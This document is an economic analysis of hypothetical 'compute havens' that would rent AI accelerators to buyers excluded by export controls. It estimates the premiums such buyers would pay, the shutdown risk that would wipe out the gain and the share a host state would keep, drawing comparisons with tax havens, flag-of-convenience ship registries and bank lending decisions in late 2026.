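The low premium comes from Moonshot's Indonesian contract. The larger deposit was worth 5% to 10% of the contract price, and a one-in-ten chance of losing the extra money added 3.5%. The total is 8.5% to 13.5%, which the table rounds to 10%. Of the three premiums, only this one comes from terms that a landlord and a tenant had agreed for a large cluster, though Moonshot later dropped the deal. Because both sides believed the deal was legal, a 10% premium outside an agreement would require several competing hosts and weak enforcement, so it is best read as a minimum.

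The middle premium is just under 80%, halfway between two estimates based on the price of a smuggled server. Freedom Bunker calculates that $3 million would pay for about six years of continuous rental of the same machine in the United States, longer than it expects the chips to be useful. If a $3 million server lasts four years and capital costs 15% a year, owning it costs $15 per GPU-hour, about 110% above the market rent. But $3 million is an asking price. In September, the price in a signed contract was 31% below the spot quotation, and the same discount in November would lower the cost to $10.30 per GPU-hour, or 45% above the market rent.

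Three other figures from today's restricted markets are close to this. The B300 server premium was 82% to 86% in April, when more servers were reaching China. MaxiDed charged 40% to 54% extra for servers on which it allowed abuse, and by 2023 Russia's prices for military and dual-use goods had risen 51% to 59% more than other buyers' prices. The resemblance is partly luck, since the first is a premium on a machine, the second is a premium on a monthly service and the third is a change in price over time. The result also depends on how long a server stays useful and what the buyer pays for it. If it lasts three years, the cost at the asking price is about 160% above the market rent. At September's contract price, a server used for four years would have cost about $7.70 per GPU-hour, almost the same as renting one abroad in October. A reasonable range for the middle case is 40% to 160%, and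 a premium near zero is possible if dealers rarely get the prices they ask.

The high premium is based on markets where buyers had the fewest alternatives. Dealers in Shenzhen were asking roughly 275% to 450% above the compliant price in November, and Russia paid Chinese suppliers about 300% more than their other customers, including for machine tools it could get almost nowhere else. MaxiDed's riskiest group of packages cost up to 248% extra. A premium this large would require a single host, no usable Chinese accelerators and a customer that cared more about getting the model soon than about its cost.

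It would also need dealers to be unable to supply a cluster. A buyer who bought 1,250 servers for $3.75 billion, trained for twelve weeks and resold them at a 20% loss would lose $750 million, so renting at $575 million would be cheaper. If the resale lost only 10%, the loss would be $375 million and buying would be cheaper. The Keelung group allegedly delivered 74 servers before prosecutors charged its members, which suggests that a private buyer would struggle to find 1,250.

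A private firm seems most likely to pay between the low and middle cases, because free models, Chinese accelerators and the need to earn a return limit its bid. Only a state or a state-funded firm is a plausible customer at 300%, but a state is also the buyer most likely to build for itself. These are judgements, and one large contract signed under a real ban would be better evidence.

The dollar figures are less certain than the percentages. At November 2025's rent of $4.55, the middle case would have cost about $164 million, nearly the same as the low case costs a year later. The cost also depends on the size of the run, and Nvidia's spokesman has said that advanced systems usually need a hundred thousand chips or more, at least ten times the cluster assumed here. A haven that could house that many would probably have few competitors, and none of the prices above comes from a sale of that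 size.

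## How much of the premium could a haven state keep?

A haven would probably keep about a tenth of the premium left after costs and risks, if foreigners owned the accelerators. For a site of 100,000 accelerators charging 80% above the compliant price, that is roughly $300 million a year out of $4.3 billion. A state that owned the site itself could earn ten times as much, but it would have to raise $7.5 billion for the accelerators and might lose them. If the state had to buy them from smugglers, almost nothing would be left to share. No such haven exists, so the prices here are based on evidence from export controls, and the host's share on tax havens and ship registries.

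### The accounting

haven rent = capacity × (excluded buyer's price − compliant price − extra cost of obtaining chips − risk cost) × host's share − expected penalties

Capacity is the number of GPU-hours sold in a year, and the four amounts in brackets are in dollars per GPU-hour. The extra cost of chips is what the host pays for its machines above the compliant price, divided by the hours they run. The risk cost is the expected loss from a shutdown. The host's share is the fraction that goes to the government and local firms, while foreign owners take the rest.

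Expected penalties come last because they fall on the whole country. A foreign company that owns nine-tenths of the site takes nine-tenths of the profit, but other states' trade measures harm the haven's exporters and banks.

When the haven can't buy accelerators legally, smugglers take their part of the premium before the haven receives any. They can also sell the same servers to buyers in China, so the haven would have to match the price there.

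The formula leaves out the ordinary profit from renting to permitted customers, on the assumption that the haven could have rented to them instead. That profit was large in late 2026, as the worked site shows.

### A site of 100,000 accelerators

A site with 100,000 B300s needs 12,500 servers, which cost $7.5 billion at $600,000 each. It would draw about 200 megawatts, or two-thirds of what SemiAnalysis estimates Chinese firms use through neoclouds in four Asian countries. If customers use the machines 85% of the time, the site sells about 745 million GPU-hours a year. At the market rent of $7.19 per GPU-hour, that brings in $5.4 billion a year, and each 10 percentage points of premium adds about $0.54 billion.

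The table applies the low, middle and high premiums estimated for a whole training run, then subtracts the yearly cost of paying extra for chips. As before, it assumes that a server lasts four years and capital costs 15% a year. An extra $600,000 per server is roughly what traders' costs and risks add under strong enforcement. An extra $2.4 million is the gap between November's asking price of $3 million and the compliant price.

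| Premium | Customers pay per year | Of which premium | Left if each server costs $600,000 extra | Left if each server costs $2.4M extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.9B | $0.5B | −$2.1B | −$10.0B |
| 80% | $9.6B | $4.3B | $1.7B | −$6.2B |
| 300% | $21.4B | $16.1B | $13.4B | $5.6B |

A host that paid $600,000 extra would need a premium of about 49% to cover it. One that paid November's asking price would need 196%, and would spend $37.5 billion equipping the site. A haven therefore needs a legal source of accelerators, or a stock bought before the restrictions, to earn much in the middle case.

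The high case is hard to believe for a site of this size. Customers would have to spend $21.4 billion a year, nearly five times what Tencent had planned to spend on Nvidia chips in 2027. A run of 20 million GPU-hours would occupy the site for only about ten days, so filling a year would take 37 such runs or a few much larger ones. A state desperate enough to pay a 300% premium may want only one run. If the host sold a tenth of its time at that premium and the rest at 10%, it would earn about $2.1 billion a year more than at the compliant price, equivalent to a 39% premium on all its time.

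A landlord with permitted customers would also make a good profit at November's rent. Income would be $5.4 billion a year, against about $2.6 billion for the machines and $0.3 billion for electricity. If permitted customers avoided the haven altogether, the remaining $2.5 billion would count as a gain from serving excluded ones. That gain depends on rents staying high, and would shrink to about $0.5 billion at the November 2025 rate.

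### What chance of shutdown removes the rent?

Suppose that each year the site either runs without interruption or closes on the first day. If it runs, it earns the premium left after chip costs, N. If it closes, its owner loses machines worth L. With a yearly chance of closure q, the expected gain is:

(1 − q) × N − q × L

The gain is zero when q, the yearly chance of closure, equals N ÷ (N + L). With an 80% premium and legally bought chips, N is $4.3 billion and L is $7.5 billion, so the gain is zero at a 36% yearly chance of closure. The table gives this threshold for other cases.

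| Premium | Legal chips, all lost | Legal chips, resold at a 20% loss | Chips that cost $600,000 extra per server, all lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 26% | No gain at any risk |
| 80% | 36% | 74% | 10% |
| 300% | 68% | 91% | 47% |

These thresholds are based on the value of new machines. Older machines are worth less, so the owner has less to lose and can accept a higher risk.

A haven's earnings would depend as much on what happens to its machines as on the premium. Server owners in Southeast Asia who lose their Chinese customers can still rent to Americans or sell the servers. If a haven broke an international agreement, all permitted customers might refuse to use its machines, or other states might disable them.

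Only one case gives a rough idea of how often such a business closes. About three years passed between October 2023, when Washington tightened its chip rules, and the remote-access rule of November 2026. One closure in three years suggests a yearly chance of about a third, close to the 36% threshold. But a single case can't support a forecast, and a haven with a powerful protector might be much safer.

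The next calculations assume a 10% chance, which is a guess. In the middle case with legal chips, it reduces the yearly gain from $4.3 billion to about $3.1 billion. If the chips cost an extra $600,000 per server, it reduces the gain to zero.

### What tax havens and ship registries collect

*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv et al.) estimates that multinational companies moved $616 billion of profit to tax havens in 2015, or 36% of what they earned outside their home countries, with a range of $369 billion to $740 billion. Foreign companies in havens report $2.77 of profit for every dollar they pay in wages, while local companies report $0.34, and the paper treats the excess as profit from elsewhere. In Ireland, which received the most, foreign companies reported $8 of profit per dollar of wages, so very little local employment came with the money.

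Tax havens' governments collected only a small part of the profits that multinationals shifted there. Garcia-Bernardo and Janský (2023) used the reports that multinationals file on their business in each country, and estimated that companies shifted over $850 billion in profits in 2017, mainly to countries with effective tax rates below 10%.

The haven's share looks larger when measured against the tax a company would otherwise owe. If a company moves $100 of profit from a country that would tax it at 25% to one that taxes it at 5%, the haven collects $5, a fifth of the $25 the first country would have collected. But a data centre's premium is money that customers have already agreed to pay, and a government that only taxes the foreign owner's profit would collect a share equal to its tax rate. So 10% is a reasonable guess for a site owned by foreigners.

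Flag states keep even less. Every merchant ship must register in some country, and many small states sell registration to foreign owners, including the owners of tankers that carry sanctioned oil. Baird Maritime's *Taking on the dark tanker fleet, part III*, a trade column from 2024, collected what some of these governments earn:

| Flag state | Government's income | Per ship |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands, 2023 | About $11 million from 4,231 ships | $2,600 |
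| Palau, 2016 | $500,000 from 275 ships | $1,800 |
| Cook Islands, 2022–23 | About $100,000 | Not known |

The Marshall Islands' registry is respectable and earns most of its income from ordinary ships. The Cook Islands figure dates from before the country registered a large number of tankers in 2024. Private companies run the Palau and Cook Islands registries and don't publish their accounts, so the companies may be earning far more than the governments.

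Even so, flag states earn very little compared with the value of the trade they serve. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimates in *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* that Russia's shadow fleet of tankers earns the Kremlin $85 billion a year. If 500 tankers each brought a government $2,600, the flag states would receive $1.3 million, or about $15 for every $1 million of oil income. Russia could presumably have earned some of that income without the shadow fleet, so the $85 billion doesn't measure what the flags are worth to it.

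Flag states earn little because shipowners can easily switch flags. RUSI's *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform* describes how Liberia removed Russian state-owned tankers from its register and Gabon quickly took them. Gabon's fleet grew from 0.8 million gross tons just before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine to 6.9 million in 2024, according to Splash247's *African flags flying high in the dark fleet era* (2024). Guinea-Bissau's register grew sixfold in about half a year. A country can start registering ships with an office and a website, but hosting 100,000 accelerators takes 200 megawatts of spare power and billions of dollars. A computing haven could therefore get at least as large a share as flag states do.

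#### Who would own the site

Foreigners own much of the data-centre industry that served Chinese customers in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero reports that American private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators, and that two operators with close ties to China, Bridge Data Centers and DayOne, hold 35% of the top ten's capacity. Banks from the region made 31% of the syndicated loans (loans from several lenders), so they earned interest. Otherwise the host countries mostly sold land and electricity.

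In the middle case, a 10% profit tax on a wholly foreign-owned site would give the haven about $310 million of the $3.1 billion. If local investors owned half the site, the haven's share, including their profits, would be 55%, or $1.7 billion. The haven could also charge double for electricity, which would bring in about another $260 million if the customer had nowhere else to go.

#### Penalties fall on everyone

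Punishments for flag states have affected more than the ships that broke the rules. Baird Maritime reports that the United Arab Emirates banned ships registered in several countries, including Albania and Cameroon, which also hurts owners who broke no rules. In July 2025, Britain and the European Union directly sanctioned the private company that manages Gabon's register, according to RUSI.

The American licence requirement for shipments to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries is similarly broad, since it also covers most buyers who have no Chinese customers. A country could lose its whole AI industry because some of its data centres served excluded buyers.

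In the foreign-owned case, a one-in-ten chance each year of penalties costing $3.1 billion would create an expected loss equal to the haven's $310 million. Singapore or Malaysia could easily lose $3.1 billion. A poor country with few exports to lose, or one already under sanctions, would risk less but would also find it harder to attract a builder and lenders.

### Do the last havens earn more?

Havens keep so little partly because they compete with each other, and closing some of them weakens that competition. Elsayyad and Konrad worked this out for tax havens in a model published in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2012. Their 2010 working paper, *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens*, gives the full argument.

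In the model, one large country, or a group of countries acting together, wants to close two havens. Some of its residents' money never leaves, some would go to only one of the havens because of its language or location, and the rest goes wherever the fee is lowest. Each haven can charge up to the tax that its customers would otherwise pay. Charging the maximum earns a haven the most from customers who would use only that haven, but undercutting the other haven wins the money that can go anywhere. No fixed pair of fees is stable, so the havens vary their fees unpredictably, and the model gives what each earns on average.

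Suppose residents have $100 billion, of which $10 billion would go only to haven A, $5 billion only to haven B and $15 billion to either. The tax is 30%.

| Havens open | A earns | B earns | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $3.0B | $2.4B | $5.4B |
| Only A | $7.5B | – | $7.5B |
| Only B | – | $6.0B | $6.0B |

If the country offers to compensate both havens on condition that both accept, neither can hope to be the last one open, and $5.4 billion is enough to close both. If it pays A $3 billion first, B's business becomes worth $6 billion, and closing both costs $9 billion. The country would recover the same amount in tax on the $30 billion that had left, so it gains nothing. Starting with B costs more, $9.9 billion, because A has more loyal customers and becomes the stronger monopolist. Elsayyad and Konrad conclude that a country should close all havens at once, or else begin with the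 largest.

In an AI agreement, the loyal customers would be those that could use only one host, perhaps because of an alliance or a network connection. If several states were competing to host training runs, closing all but one of these havens could raise the premium from the low case towards the high one.

#### Objections to the model

The model fits computing less well than money. Its havens can accept unlimited deposits, while a data centre has a fixed number of accelerators. When a rival closes, a full site can raise its price but can't take the rival's customers. The model also assumes a fixed amount of money seeking a haven, whereas a developer facing a higher price for computing can train a smaller AI model, wait or give up.

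Elsayyad and Konrad assume that havens keep the whole fee. They argue that if financial firms inside a haven compete, the government can capture the fee through licence charges. The ship registries are a reason not to assume that governments do so in practice.

The model doesn't allow new havens to open, but in ship registration they opened within months. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, reports that stricter checks by established flag states drove tankers to registries in countries such as Benin, The Gambia and Sierra Leone. Easy entry keeps prices down, but fewer countries could build a large AI site, so the last-haven effect should be stronger in computing than in shipping.

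The buyer can also do without a haven. According to RUSI, pressure on foreign registries has pushed part of Russia's shadow fleet onto Russia's own register. An excluded state with enough accelerators could likewise train its models at home, so even the only remaining haven couldn't charge more than doing so would cost.

Elsayyad and Konrad assume that havens close in return for money, and say they chose this mainly for simplicity. Governments usually threaten havens instead, which can work where buying them out would be too expensive. By 2016 more than 100 jurisdictions, including Switzerland, had promised to exchange tax information automatically, according to *Buckling under pressure* (Konrad and Stolper, 2016). That is more cooperation than one would expect from the last-haven argument, though the remaining havens did gain for a time. Konrad and Stolper cite an estimate that earlier information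 treaties moved deposits to the least cooperative havens.

#### Customers have to trust the haven

Konrad and Stolper add to the earlier model that a haven's resistance to foreign pressure and its number of customers depend on each other. The haven resists only if it has enough customers to make the business worth the trouble, and customers come only if they expect it to resist. If they all expect it to give in, they stay away, and it then has no reason to hold out.

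They find that havens that charge moderate fees can resist the most pressure. A haven that charges very little earns too little to make resisting worthwhile, and one that charges a great deal leaves its customers no reward for the risk that it will stop protecting them. HavenCo's customers on Sealand had a similar reason to doubt their host. A computing haven might therefore earn more over several years by charging an 80% premium and persuading customers that it will last than by charging 300%.

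Higher taxes elsewhere also let a haven withstand more pressure, because customers save more by using it. A strict limit on training could have the same effect by making the haven's capacity more valuable to those who want to exceed the limit.

### How lenders reacted in November 2026

The banks that finance data centres repriced the risk of hosting Chinese customers within days, and some had started earlier. The Business Times' *'Data centre financing may hit the brakes'* reports that in the preceding couple of months, lenders had sought large termination fees, bigger upfront payments and early repayment on loans for chips that Chinese customers would use. One proposed term would have made GMI Cloud repay its whole loan if Washington put Tencent on a list of restricted companies.

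By 17 November, the day after Washington announced its new rules, lenders across Asia were trying to work out how the rules affected existing and planned loans. Five lenders considering a loan to Aolani, a Singapore neocloud, had discussed pulling out or staying away, and some bankers called the deal dead, according to The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*. By 18 November, Citi and JPMorgan had added terms on American chip exports to a loan for Bridge Data Centers, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Dina (2026) in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*.

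NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*, a Bloomberg story from late November, describes the state of four loans.

| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centers | $6.6B | ByteDance | Some lenders delayed while they made more checks |
| Aolani | $480M | ByteDance | Several banks were reassessing it |
| Digital Halo | $372M | Alibaba | One bank declined and others asked more questions |
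| GMI Cloud | $300M | Tencent | At least one fund declined |

These loans total about $7.75 billion, slightly more than the accelerators for the illustrative site would cost. That total overstates the money at stake, because only part of the Bridge loan is for sites with Chinese tenants. Banks were still delaying the Bridge loan on 4 December. Lenders increasingly wanted borrowers to show an American export licence before drawing money to buy chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026).

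Lenders reacted mainly by withholding money. None of these accounts gives a higher interest rate, so the price of the risk must be inferred. On $7.5 billion of machines, 7 extra percentage points of interest would cost about $0.53 billion a year and use up a 10% premium. This matches the 7% shutdown threshold in the low case, because a lender that expected to lose everything in one year out of fourteen would want about 7 points extra.

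S&P Global Ratings wrote that lenders and operators would probably stay more cautious even if Washington reversed the rule at once. NDTV reports that DayOne, whose biggest customer is ByteDance, paused its plans for an American stock-market listing, and that a group including BlackRock was considering a lower offer for a set of Asian data centres. A trade lawyer quoted by NDTV thought the rule would slow construction but not stop it.

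Existing sites face a different loss, which is the rent they would miss while empty. If the illustrative site stood empty for three months while its owner looked for new tenants, it would lose $1.3 billion, as much as a 10% premium would bring in over two and a half years. Garcia Herrero estimates that Chinese owners or tenants account for more than 45% of capacity in Malaysia and Thailand, so many landlords there could be looking for tenants at the same time. They may also be unable to get new machines. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that ByteDance might abandon its deal with Aolani because the site could no longer get Nvidia's chips.

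These borrowers and their banks thought they were within the law. A haven that openly broke an agreement would lose access to lenders such as Citi and the large Singapore banks, and might have to rely on its customers' money. As a precedent, Garcia Herrero reports that 15 Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion, or 64%, of ByteDance's syndicated loan, which reports have linked to data centres in Southeast Asia. But if the customer's own country pays for the machines, the customer will probably own them, leaving the haven with only land, power and permission to sell.

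### Does tighter enforcement make havens richer?

Tighter enforcement raises the premium but reduces the amount sold, so the total premium collected can rise or fall. The ten buyers in the earlier demand example illustrate this. They value a server at between $0.7 million and $5 million, and permitted buyers pay $0.6 million.

| Servers that reach the market | Price | Premium per server | Total premium |
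|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $1.1M | $0.5M | $4.0M |
| 6 | $1.7M | $1.1M | $6.6M |
| 4 | $2.5M | $1.9M | $7.6M |
| 3 | $3.0M | $2.4M | $7.2M |
| 1 | $5.0M | $4.4M | $4.4M |

Sellers as a group earn nearly twice as much when enforcement cuts supply from eight servers to four, but their earnings start to fall if it cuts supply further. Their costs would also rise as supply shrinks, so their profits would peak earlier than the total premium does.

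Nobody knows which side of the peak the 2026 market was on, because no one has published sales figures. The premium on a B300 server rose from about $450,000 in April to $2.4 million at November's asking price, so traders' total income above the compliant price rose unless the number of servers sold fell by more than 81%.

A haven gains from a rival's closure only if the premium rises enough to make up for any increase in its own risk of shutdown. The illustrative site with legal chips, an 80% premium and a 10% yearly chance of shutdown is worth $3.1 billion a year to its owners and host together. If enforcement closes a rival and the premium rises to 120%, the site is worth more than that as long as its own yearly chance of shutdown stays below about 24%. If that chance rises to 40%, the site is worth $0.9 billion a year.

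The haven's earnings therefore depend on the form of enforcement. Stopping shipments of accelerators raises rents everywhere, which benefits a haven that already has its machines and hurts one that still has to buy them from smugglers. Threatening the site raises the risk cost and may scare away lenders before anything closes. Penalties on customers reduce the haven's rent whether or not it already has its machines, because they lower what customers will pay and how much they will buy.
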